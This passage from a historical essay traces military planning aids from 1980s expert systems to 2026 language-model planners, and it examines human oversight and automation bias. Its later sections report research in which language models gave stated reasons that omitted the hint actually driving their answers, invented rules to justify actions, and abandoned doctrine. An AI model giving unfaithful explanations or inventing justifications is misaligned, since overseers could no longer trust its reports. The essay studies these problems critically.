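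Another member of the War College group pointed out that a headquarters could lose a key planner to exhaustion or death, and that an expert system would then preserve some of that person's knowledge. He still wanted the system to work with a user, because it could not think creatively.

A staff's interest in protecting its own role could keep decisions with people, but it is not a good reason for leaving decisions to them, because it does not show that they decide better. Better technology would not remove this interest, since a program that gives better advice is a greater threat to the people who used to give it. Those people could also make the program worse by withholding what they know, then cite its poor advice as a reason to keep human advisers.

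Albano and Gearhart thought users would come to trust the program once it often produced the same solutions as other methods, only faster. Those results would be good evidence that the program saved time, but they would give users little evidence about cases where the program and the officer disagreed, which is when the final choice matters.

### The dispute over Strategic Computing

The argument was also public, because DARPA promised to bring machine intelligence into combat through its Strategic Computing program. In a news report from about 1984, Schwartz wrote that Pentagon officials had told Congress that people and computers would work as "collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. The word did not specify whether the person or the computer would prevail if they disagreed.

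Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticised the plan in an assessment printed in Computers and People (1985). They argued that AI programs, like all computer systems, may act wrongly in situations that nobody anticipated, and they opposed using them for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. Better programs would not easily answer this argument, because no test can include situations that nobody thought of. But people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so the argument needs the further claim that people at least tend to notice when a situation is strange.

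*Pentagon Program Is at Cutting Edge of Artificial Intelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) quotes another critic, David Morrison of the Center for Defense Information, a group that monitored the Pentagon. He called the Defense Department's hopes for a network of thinking computers attractive but "not very realistic".

According to the same article, the program's researchers were working on the problem of unexpected facts. Piero Bonissone's team at General Electric was developing battle planning software that had to revise its conclusions as reports came in. He explained the task with the example of a party guest who hopes for a ride home. The guest learns that the driver's car has broken down, then that it will be ready in an hour, and then that six other people came in it. Each fact reverses the previous conclusion. The software would do this using odds that people had supplied beforehand,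 so it could handle a surprising combination of facts better than a new kind of fact.

Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, defended the program in *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985). He called it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled, and troubled by problems of definition, "but basically sound". The two assessments can be reconciled, because a research program can be worth funding even if using its results in a nuclear crisis would be unwise.

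Computer scientists also had a stake in the outcome. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* describes the agency as the largest single funder of computer science in the United States. Many of the people best able to judge the plan therefore worked in a field that depended on its sponsor, though this does not make the defence of the program wrong.

Even people who had built military expert systems disagreed about their future. The War College study quotes Gary Martins, who had launched ROSIE, the language RAND used for its targeting program TATR. By December 1986 he doubted that AI would survive to the end of the decade. Steven Andriole, who had led the design of the planning aid TACPLAN, had predicted enormous progress within five to ten years. Neither forecast could settle who should make decisions, but Andriole's made the question more urgent. Looking back, Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer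 technology*, a review of a history of the program, described repeated changes of goals but called it misleading to label the program a failure.

### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". People often confused it with Strategic Computing. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that senior figures in Strategic Computing denied any connection between the two. It also quotes a 1988 paper by Chris Hables Gray, who thought the missile defence system's battle manager was conceptually part of Strategic Computing, though not administratively.

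Missile defence was the hardest case for anyone who wanted to leave decisions to people. According to Gozzo, the best time to destroy a missile was while its engines were burning, because it was easy to see and had not yet released its warheads and decoys. The engines of the SS-18, a large Soviet missile, burned for about five minutes, but those of the American MX burned for about 150 seconds, so a future Soviet missile might allow no more time.

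Suppose, as an invented example, that the sensors need 30 seconds to detect a launch and rule out a false signal, and the weapons need 60 seconds to aim and reach their targets. A person would then have 210 seconds to decide whether to fire at an SS-18, or 60 seconds for a missile as fast as the MX. If the attack consisted of 600 of these faster missiles and one officer had to approve each shot separately, the officer would have a tenth of a second for each. At most, an officer could approve the defence as a whole, and even then would have little evidence beyond what the computer displayed.

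Many of the people Gozzo interviewed accepted this. The majority distinguished peacetime, when a person could have some role, from a crisis, when an expert system would have to take over and a person could only override it. One of them wanted to "keep him in the loop but out of the way". Others replied that the public would never accept a system without a person in it. One interviewee expected the program to report officially that people would be in the loop, although they would not be.

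The last remark describes a final choice that is only nominal. An officer with 60 seconds to stop the system can veto it, but needs a reason to do so. If the officer's only information comes from the sensors and software that have just reported an attack, the officer cannot independently tell a real attack from a fault.

The usual reasons for leaving the decision to a person apply differently to automatic missile defence. A person might well have better common sense than the program but no time to use it. People could still be responsible, but they would have to exercise that responsibility earlier, by deciding whether to build the system, when to switch it on and what it could fire at. The consequences of an error would also depend on the weapon. In the design Gozzo described, the interceptors were non-nuclear, so firing at a harmless rocket would be a much smaller mistake than launching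 nuclear missiles at another country. That makes automatic defence easier to justify than automatic retaliation, though shooting down another country's rocket in a crisis could still help to start a war.

Validation was the greatest difficulty. The designers could test parts of the system and simulate the rest, but they could not test the whole system in a realistic war. Some of Gozzo's interviewees pointed out that the objects the sensors had to recognise might be new, because an enemy could keep its decoys secret until the attack. The attack would then be the program's first real test, and nobody would be able to check its decisions in time.

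## Planning aids in military use and in experiments, 1990 to 2010

The best-known American planning aid of the 1990s dealt with transport, whereas most of the arguments of the 1980s had concerned battles. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving an army to Saudi Arabia. By its own count, the US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM) moved about 504,000 people, 6.1 million tons of petroleum products and 3.7 million tons of other cargo to the region in roughly seven months. Partway through, its planners began using a new program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). Supporters later claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of spending on artificial intelligence.

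### Transport planning before DART

A deployment plan was mostly a database of "movement requirements", each describing a unit or a load of cargo, its route and the dates on which it had to move. A medium-sized plan had about 7,000 of them, and a large one had 40,000. Headquarters around the world shared these databases through a network called the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System, or JOPES.

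Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, describe the problems with this arrangement. Creating or changing a list often took longer than the crisis lasted. Viewing and editing the data was slow and awkward, and people without long experience could hardly use the system. Planners ran a separate simulation to find out whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time. Days could pass before they were able to act on its results, which limited how many versions of a plan they could test.

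Berliner and colleagues worked for the organisations that developed DART, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the old methods. But they mainly complained that the Pentagon bought computers so slowly that its planners lacked the modern workstations, graphical screens and relational databases that businesses and universities already used. They did not claim that the military lacked some advanced form of AI.

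### How DART checked a plan

DART copied a plan from JOPES to a workstation, where the planner could edit it, simulate it and send it back. In an invented example of this process, a brigade's tanks weigh 12,000 tons and its ammunition 6,000 tons. Ships carrying both will reach the same port on the morning of day 25, and the brigade must have everything by the end of day 27.

1. The planner runs a ready-made search for common errors. It finds an ammunition shipment that is due to arrive before it leaves, and the planner corrects the date.
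2. The planner enters the transport situation: how many ships and aircraft there are, which ports they can use, and whether the Suez and Panama canals are open.
3. A graph compares the work planned for the port with its capacity. The port can unload 4,000 tons a day, so 18,000 tons will take four and a half days, and the last cargo will come ashore on day 29.
4. The planner selects all the ammunition records and, with one command, sends them to a second port that can unload 3,000 tons a day. The ammunition will now be ashore by the end of day 26 and the tanks by the end of day 27.
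5. The planner runs a transport simulation to check that the ships can still keep to the schedule. If they can't, the planner changes the plan and runs the simulation again.

DART found the problem, but the planner had to repair it and notice that someone would have to drive the ammunition from the second port to the brigade in one day. DART kept a history of changes and could undo recent ones, so trying an idea was easy. The planner looked at graphs and maps and changed something to see what followed, rather than asking WHY, as a MYCIN user could.

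DART was therefore closer to a decision support system than to an expert system. Its designers also intended it to write plans, by expanding a short list of major forces into thousands of detailed movements, but by December 1992 they had not integrated that part. In January 1992, the research institute SRI had connected DART to SOCAP, an AI program that generated military plans, for a demonstration at the Pentagon and US Central Command.

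### A program built during a deployment

DARPA had conceived DART as a test bed for research, with no single set of requirements. It was part of a planning research programme that DARPA ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. *Smart Planning* (Tate 1996), the introduction to a volume of results from that work, puts the programme's budget at about $66 million for 1989 to 1998.

In the autumn of 1990, USTRANSCOM urgently needed help planning the deployment to Saudi Arabia. Its planning staff told the developers what it needed most, and they built a working prototype in about eight weeks. The staff wrote down its requirements while the programmers were already at work. USTRANSCOM published its concept for using DART on 30 October and a functional specification on 10 November. The test plan, test report and first user's manual are all dated 16 November.

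That winter, planners used DART at USTRANSCOM and at the US European Command, which was sending forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. After the war, several commands used it extensively for planning conferences, special studies, exercises and crises. The developers held twelve progress reviews between January and October 1991, and users could report faults and propose changes.

DART's continued use after the emergency is good evidence that planners found it helpful, as the Pacific Fleet's staff had found FRESH. Evidence of how much it improved their plans is harder to find. Berliner and colleagues set targets that a staff should be able to edit and refine a thirty-day plan with 7,000 movement requirements within six hours, and analyse three courses of action within two hours. They thought that only planners doing their actual jobs could determine whether DART was a significant improvement.

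The targets show that military planners wanted an aid that let them make changes quickly, find errors, learn the program without months of training and have time to consider more alternatives. DART could also influence the choice between those alternatives without recommending one. A commander who learns that one plan will put the army in place ten days later than another has a strong reason to choose the faster plan.

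### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

The most famous claim about DART is that the money it saved in the Gulf War repaid the government's earlier investment in AI, but accounts differ on which investment that was. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, compares two versions and creates a third by loosely paraphrasing one of them. Tate gives a fourth, crediting it to a US Commerce Department report of August 1994.

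| Where the claim appears | What DART repaid or justified |
|---|---|
| Tate, citing the Commerce Department | All US government investment in AI and knowledge-based systems over 30 years |
| Victor Reis, a former DARPA director, cited in *ARPA and SCI* | All of DARPA's investment in AI over 30 years, within a few months |
| Roland and Shiman | The AI spending in Strategic Computing |
| *ARPA and SCI*, in its own words | The whole cost of Strategic Computing |

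None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings. Roland and Shiman wrote only that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify the spending, which is a weaker claim than that it saved the money. Reis had directed DARPA from April 1990 to June 1991, so he was judging a project that his own agency had paid for. The Commerce Department also had a policy argument that a spectacular return on earlier funding would have supported. According to Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*, the department found that the United States was losing its lead in AI, partly because federal funding had dropped.

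The cost of the airlift gives a rough idea of how large the savings would have had to be. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* puts a typical mission to the Gulf at $280,000 and counts more than 25,000 missions by August 1991. At that price, the airlift cost about $7 billion. To save the $1 billion that DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, planners would have had to avoid about 3,600 missions, or one in seven. Repaying the $66 million planning programme would have taken only 236 missions, less than 1 percent of the total. (Savings on ships would also count, so these figures do not set an upper limit.)

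The smaller saving is easy to believe. The larger one is possible, but DART had little time to achieve it. USTRANSCOM's official history, *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*, grew out of a volume covering the deployment from 7 August 1990 to 10 March 1991. Nearly half of that period had passed when the developers finished their first test report in mid-November, and better planning could not change the sailings and flights already made.

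It would also be hard to separate DART's contribution from other improvements made during those months. The Military Airlift Command had a new scheduling system of its own, ADANS, developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If better scheduling saved 500 flights, both programs might have contributed. Even DART's share of the savings would not come entirely from AI research, since its database and graphics also helped planners.

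DARPA did not emphasize the claim in DARPA (1997), a survey of its most successful technologies. The survey has an entry for the Pilot's Associate, which never became part of an operational aircraft, but none for DART, and its chapter on information technology does not mention DART. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the survey describes its list as incomplete and as omitting cases that could not be clearly documented.

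*ARPA and SCI* points out that even if DART did repay thirty years of research, this might mainly show how expensive wars are, how inefficient military logistics had been or how little the government had invested in AI. It is well established that planners used DART during the war and kept using it, but the claim about repayment relies on the word of people with an interest in the field, and there is no published calculation to check.

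### Why transport was easier than combat

Transport planners took up these tools more readily than combat planners did, partly because they could check the advice. If DART shows that a port will be overloaded, a planner can look up the port's capacity and check the arithmetic. Staff can't check a program's prediction that the enemy will retreat after losing a bridge in the same way. They can examine the rule behind the prediction, but whether it holds depends on what the enemy chooses to do.

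Transport also has measurable costs. A flight to the Gulf typically burned almost a million pounds of fuel, so a schedule that delivers the same cargo on time with ten fewer flights saves $2.8 million. Combat planners have no common unit for comparing a day's delay with fifty casualties or the loss of a hill. The four coal projects in Shanxi raised a similar problem, but in war the enemy also affects the result of each option.

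Mistakes in transport are usually easier to repair than mistakes in an attack. If ammunition arrives at the wrong port, the army can send trucks to fetch it. The army may lose three days and a good deal of money, but its planners learn that something in the schedule was wrong. A brigade that attacks in the wrong place may lose hundreds of soldiers before anyone can change the plan. Even then, the staff may not know whether the advice was poor or the brigade was unlucky.

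The military's list of functions for JOPES reflects this difference. Berliner and colleagues compared DART against the list and found that it fully supported tasks such as identifying what had to move and determining whether ports could handle it. DART only partly supported, or might partly support, other tasks, including "develop military options" and ranking courses of action by suitability, acceptability and feasibility. Unlike feasibility, which is largely a matter of ships and dates, suitability depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

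The contrast has limits. Transport advice is only as good as the data, and Berliner and colleagues expected that making the data easier to see would show that it needed to be more accurate. An enemy that mines a harbour can also make a transport plan almost as uncertain as a battle plan. DART also had an advantage unrelated to logistics, because it arrived during a crisis, when its users urgently needed help and its developers could get their attention. A combat planning aid tested in peacetime had to compete with methods staffs already knew.

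### JADE and the reuse of old plans

DARPA's planning programme then turned to generating the detailed plan, a task DART had left unfinished. BBN, one of DART's builders, developed the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution (JADE), which was still a prototype in 1999. JADE was based on the observation that military planners rarely start from scratch and instead adapt an earlier plan for a similar mission.

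JADE combined this method, known as case-based planning, with a program that could build parts of a plan from goals and rules. In an invented example, a planner has to send help to an island after an earthquake. The planner searches a library of past plans, finds a hospital unit from a hurricane relief operation and drags it onto the island on a map. The hurricane plan sent the unit's equipment by ship to a deep-water port, but the island has only a small harbour. JADE checks the borrowed unit against its knowledge base and the mission's goals, and alerts the planner that the equipment needs another route.

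These reminders resembled the warnings KNOBS gave about an officer's entries, but JADE also supplied much of the draft. That material came from people who had planned a similar operation, so it could include useful details that nobody had thought to write as rules, as well as the planners' mistakes. If the hurricane planners had sent too few interpreters and the knowledge base had no rule about interpreters, JADE would repeat the shortage without warning the user.

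The developers later demonstrated JADE and integrated it into the Global Command and Control System, the network that American headquarters used to follow and direct operations. JADE produced the same kind of deployment list that DART edited, so planners could still check the list against ships, ports and dates.

### From a commander's sketch to a battle plan

In 1996 the Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began work on CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, with money from the Army. The tool was meant to help the staff of a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, with the harder problem of planning combat.

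In the Army's usual procedure, the commander outlines at least three courses of action, often as a sketch with a few sentences of explanation. The staff then spends two to eight hours working out what each one would require. It records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table that shows what each unit should do, and where, in each period. CADET took over most of this second step. It ran on a laptop and took the outline, a description of the forces on both sides and a digital map as input.

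The program worked by dividing large tasks into smaller ones. An invented attack on a bridge shows the method:

1. The commander's sketch sends a tank battalion to capture the bridge. CADET's knowledge base shows that such an attack needs reconnaissance, artillery fire and a route, so the program adds these tasks.
2. It chooses a route that balances speed against exposure to enemy fire, and assigns a unit and a time to each task.
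3. Its rules predict that the enemy will send reserves towards the bridge. The program adds an air strike to delay them.
4. It estimates losses and the use of fuel and ammunition. The battalion will run short of fuel after the attack, so the program adds a stop to refuel.
5. The stop delays the next task, and the program adjusts the schedule.

CADET went back and forth between tasks, routes, schedules and losses, because a change in one could affect all the others. Step 3 imitated how an American staff talks through a plan, with an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction. But the program took the enemy's reactions from its rules, while an officer playing the enemy might think of an unusual one.

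The commander still chose where to attack, but the details CADET worked out could affect that choice. If its rules overestimated losses at river crossings, every plan that crossed a river would look worse than it was, and the commander might abandon a good one. The error would be hard to trace through hundreds of connected tasks.

### CADET against human staffs

Ground, Kott and Budd (2002) reported in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* that CADET "compared favorably with human planners". Its developers tested this in a comparison similar to a Turing test, in which the judges did not know whether people or a computer had made the plans.

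CADET's developers tested it on five scenarios from US Army exercises, for which officers had already drawn up synchronization matrices. A retired Army officer used CADET to make matrices for the same scenarios, then reviewed and lightly edited them. The developers gave all the matrices the same appearance, and nine serving officers, mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded them.

| | Human staff | CADET and one editor |
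|---|---|---|
| People | 4 or 5 officers, typically | 1 retired officer |
| Time for each plan | 3 to 4 hours | Under 2 minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of editing |
| Total work for each plan | About 16 person-hours | About 0.4 person-hours |

The average grades were statistically indistinguishable, so one person using CADET had produced plans that experienced officers rated about as highly as a staff's, with one-fortieth of the work. This was better evidence than the developers of TATR or KNOBS had offered, because the judges were serving officers who did not know which plans had been made with CADET.

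The CADET experiment did not prove that the plans were equally good, because with only nine judges and five scenarios it could have missed a real difference. The officer who edited CADET's plans may have been unusually skilled, and may have removed mistakes that a tired captain would have left in. Most importantly, the judges graded the plans as documents, and a matrix can be complete, tidy and consistent with Army doctrine and still fail because the enemy does something unexpected. The hours of planning that CADET saved may also have been useful, since officers who argue over a plan for three hours learn why each part is there, which helps when they have to change it during the battle.

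An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth ran another experiment in 2000, with CADET as the core of a larger system. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, had four hours of training on the software. In the first scenario, one group planned by hand and the other used the computer. The groups swapped methods for the second scenario, which reduced the risk that one method would look better because it had the better officers. Each group had to produce three sketched courses of action and one synchronization matrix.

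The officers were generally satisfied with the computer's products and made only a few changes. The experimenters took this as a sign that the officers agreed with most of the plan. But the officers may not have examined it closely enough to find its faults.

From 2000 to 2002, DARPA also connected CADET to a program that generated courses of action, so that the computer could supply the outline as well as the details. CADET's ideas influenced RAID, a program DARPA began in 2004 to predict an enemy's actions. The Army and the Marine Corps later adopted technology from RAID.

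### Deep Green

In 2008 DARPA invited proposals for Deep Green, a more ambitious attempt to help Army commanders. A conventional staff makes a plan and revises it when events depart from it. Deep Green was supposed to keep predicting where the battle might go, so that the commander would have options ready before a crisis arrived. Its design had three main parts:

- **Commander's Associate** would turn a commander's freehand sketch into a plan and later present decisions that the commander needed to make.
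- **Blitzkrieg** would simulate the plan and produce many possible futures.
- **Crystal Ball** would use reports from the field to estimate which futures were becoming more likely, and would select the most useful options to show the commander.

The number of possible futures was a serious difficulty. If each side has three options at each of five points in a battle, there are nine combinations at each point and 9⁵, or 59,049, possible sequences. Nobody could review them all, so Crystal Ball would have to select a few based on their likelihood, usefulness and flexibility.

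Crystal Ball would have had a great deal of influence by selecting which futures to show the commander, as the Pilot's Associate did when it held back advice. Its estimates of how likely each future was would also have depended on assumptions about an enemy who was trying to be unpredictable. If it gave a surprise attack a probability of 1 percent, it might hide the future the commander most needed to prepare for.

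Deep Green did not become an operational system. DART had helped planners with lists they already kept, while Deep Green needed several difficult technologies to work together. It had to interpret a sketch, simulate both sides faster than the battle moved, and use incomplete reports to identify which simulated future was coming. A weakness in any of these would have affected the advice, as the developers of the Pilot's Associate had found twenty years earlier.

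### Following advice that is wrong

All these programs left the final choice with an officer. Meanwhile, psychologists were testing how well people use that authority when a computer gives them bad advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which described an experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. The students watched several gauges while doing other tasks. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be.

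Students who relied on the computer responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it failed to report. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students followed it in about 65 percent of cases. They had the authority to refuse and the information they needed, but many did not check.

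These rates apply only to cases in which the computer was wrong, so they do not mean that people are always better off without one. Suppose that 1,000 events occur, that students without a computer miss 3 percent, or 30, and that students with a computer respond to everything it reports but miss 41 percent of what it overlooks. The students with a computer would miss about 4 events if it overlooked 10, and 41 if it overlooked 100. The computer therefore helps only if it overlooks fewer than about 73 events, or 7 percent. An airlift command could measure whether its program was above or below such a limit, but a brigade preparing for its first battle could not.

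Experienced professionals had the same problem. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to flag. When a false message warned of an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed a normal engine. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance did not reduce the errors, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes.

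This complicates the argument that a person should approve each decision so that someone is responsible for it. An officer who is formally responsible may still not check the advice. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who had studied how operators redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight, wrote in 2004 that time pressure can make the bias worse. Once a computer offers a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it. Cummings therefore advised against high levels of automation for urgent military decisions in changing conditions.

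The experiments cannot establish how often real commanders accept bad advice. A student or a pilot in a simulator has seconds or minutes to respond, while a planning staff may have hours. Its officers can check one another's work, call a subordinate unit or compare the program's plan with their own. But a staff in war may be exhausted, and its members may hesitate to question a plan the commander already likes. Error rates in a headquarters could therefore be higher or lower than those in a flight simulator.

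Officers in the Fort Leavenworth experiment made few changes to the computer's plans. To help interpret this result, the experimenters could have planted serious mistakes in some of the plans, such as a route across a destroyed bridge, and counted how many the officers caught. If the officers had corrected nearly all of them, their acceptance of the other plans would have been much better evidence that the advice was good.

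## Machine-learned advice and human approval since 2017

Until the 2010s, people wrote the rules for most military advisory programs. Some tasks are hard to capture this way. An analyst can recognise a truck from above at a glance but would struggle to write rules for doing so. Machine learning removed much of the need to write rules. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a program, called a model, until its output fits a large collection of examples. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used this method to find objects in drone video.

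*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the same shift across decision support systems, whose developers once wrote rules by hand and now train programs on data. In 1987 the officers at the Army War College thought that writing the rules for a corps planning system might take eight to twelve years. The newer programs can process images, radar signals and telephone calls. Some include language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can draft reports or answer questions in ordinary English.

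Learned models can also take in facts that nobody planned for. In the invented case of the destroyer Alder, the expert system recommended Birch because none of its five rules mentioned the storm. An officer could give a language model the weather report along with the ship data, and the model might well infer that Birch would arrive too late. But if the model still recommended Birch, the officer could not look up the faulty rule, and no specialist could fix the problem by rewriting one rule, as MYCIN's physicians could.

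### Why a model's reasons are not a rule trace

A language model will give reasons if the officer asks for them, and many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The model generates these reasons as text, and its answer does not have to depend on them, even though they look like MYCIN's replies to HOW. MYCIN's engine recorded each rule as it applied it, and its conclusions came only from those rules.

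*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning using *P* for the prompt (the user's question and data), *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written steps (*P* → *C* → *A*). It is unfaithful if the prompt also affects the answer directly (*P* → *A*). The written steps may then look sensible and even match the answer, although something else produced it.

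An invented test shows how a shortcut could come to light:

1. An officer gives the model the data on Birch and Cedar. It recommends Cedar because Cedar has no other commitments.
2. The officer starts again with the same data and adds that the admiral has always liked Birch. The model now recommends Birch because it knows the area.
3. Each explanation is reasonable. But if repeated trials give the same result, the remark about the admiral is changing the recommendation, and the second explanation leaves it out.

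Researchers have found this behaviour in real models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which models often gave the answer suggested by a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint. It also cites evidence that a model can keep writing out reasoning long after its answer is settled.

Another test is to alter the written reasoning. If someone changes "Birch is 600 miles away" to "1,100 miles" and the model still chooses Birch, the distance probably did not affect the answer. *Position* (2026) describes a test that an officer could run without access to the model's workings. The officer changes the factor given as decisive in the model's answer, asks again and checks whether the new answer changes accordingly. This adds time to every recommendation, and speed is usually the reason for using the model.

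A model's stated reasons can still be useful. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, they tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, as it might when calculating sailing times for a long voyage. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an officer can't assume that reasons which were reliable for sailing times will be reliable for a judgment about the enemy.

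MYCIN's rule traces could not show why a rule was true or how much caution the system's authors had built into a number. But a user could be sure that the trace included every rule that had contributed to the conclusion, whereas a language model's stated reasons may leave out something that affected its answer.

### Designs that put the rules back

Several recent designs let a learned model draft the plan and use written rules to check it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe one from Zhengzhou University in China, for air attacks on a defended target:

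1. A program called Pathfinder proposes routes that avoid the main threats.
2. Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each route.
3. Planner, which uses a language model, writes a timed list of actions for the bombers and fighters.
4. Validator checks the list against written rules on matters such as ammunition and timing. If the plan breaks a rule, Validator returns the error to Planner for repair.

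KNOBS checked plans in a similar way in 1980, but it sent its objections to an officer, who had to decide which entry was wrong. Here one program corrects another, and the commander receives ranked plans at the end. This saves work, but the commander may never learn that a plan needed five repairs.

In a two-dimensional simulation, the system's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for plans by the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results depended heavily on the simulated enemy. In the easier scenario, plans by another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded in 67 percent of trials when a general language model controlled the defence, but in only 4 percent when the researchers' specially trained opponent did. The figures for the general model are all multiples of one third, which suggests that it had only three trials. Validator can establish that the bombers have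 enough ammunition, but any estimate of whether the plan will defeat a clever enemy is limited by the quality of the simulated opponent.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), three South Korean researchers, one of them at the defence ministry, propose a different mixture in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Simple rules would describe the battlefield, and learned models would estimate where unseen enemy units are. The models would start from the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and then adjust for the terrain and for units scouts had seen. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so a commander could see which parts were guesses. The KGB's VRYAN model produced a single score that did not show this. The researchers have not reported a test of the design.

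*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require the program to link each recommendation to the data it consulted, and a person to approve anything that could affect operations or weapons. Linking advice to its sources is easier than tracing a model's reasoning. An officer can open a cited weather report and check whether it mentions a storm, but cannot see how much the storm counted in the recommendation.

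Tests of language models suggest why designers want such safeguards. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions and found that they often abandoned doctrine when a scenario put them at an overwhelming disadvantage. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values, and some invented rules to justify their actions. *ARMOR 2025* recommends a separate program that checks advice against doctrine and refers doubtful cases to a person.

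Such a checker could catch an invented rule by looking it up. It would be much less help in deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, because no one has turned that judgment into a formula. It would therefore pass many of the hardest cases to a person.

### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software companies built planning tools and tested them against military staff. In the first, the tools reportedly made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In the second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per course of action.

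Some of the machines' plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He thought a person would have to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future". Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people, which is consistent with these errors if people also made mistakes. In one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

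The volume of advice also made it hard to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need more than 100 hours to check those from one company. The officer would have to let the software choose which ones to display, as Deep Green was meant to do.

The third experiment, in Las Vegas in September 2025, produced the most striking comparison. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

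| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 19 minutes | Up to 90 percent less; under one minute in some cases |
| Options judged viable and tactically valid | 48 percent | 97 percent for the best tool |

The 90 percent figure refers to speed, and the only published figure for the quality of the AI plans is the best tool's 97 percent. Six companies and one Air Force team took part, so the comparison is between the best of several tools and the typical human result. The best group of officers may have done much better than 48 percent, and the weakest tool much worse than 97 percent.

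The conditions also favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to deal with ships, space and cyberspace, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally used. People and machines received the same instructions, about 20 pages long, but people forgot some of them.

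The company behind the best tool had also reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the descriptions so that its software could read them. This resembled the old work of knowledge engineering but took far less time. Part of the 97 percent is due to the people who prepared the data, and in a war they might not have time to do it again. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

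Even with these limits, the result is impressive. People in a real crisis would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the conditions were at least partly fair. But neither account specifies whether the graders knew which plans came from machines, whereas the judges in the CADET trial did not know. Producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

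First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her assessment suggests also testing the CADET trial's arrangement, in which a person corrects the machine's draft.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven had by then grown into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help the military find targets and coordinate operations. When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Maven identified possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, while Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort the information and set priorities.

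The same article, by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, classes Maven as a decision support system, not a weapon. Officials quoted in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) placed Maven between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews by people, who have traditionally included lawyers and commanders. Staff once took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

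The United States also struck a school in the town of Minab that day with two Tomahawk missiles, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. New walls and entrances had separated the school from the base by 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

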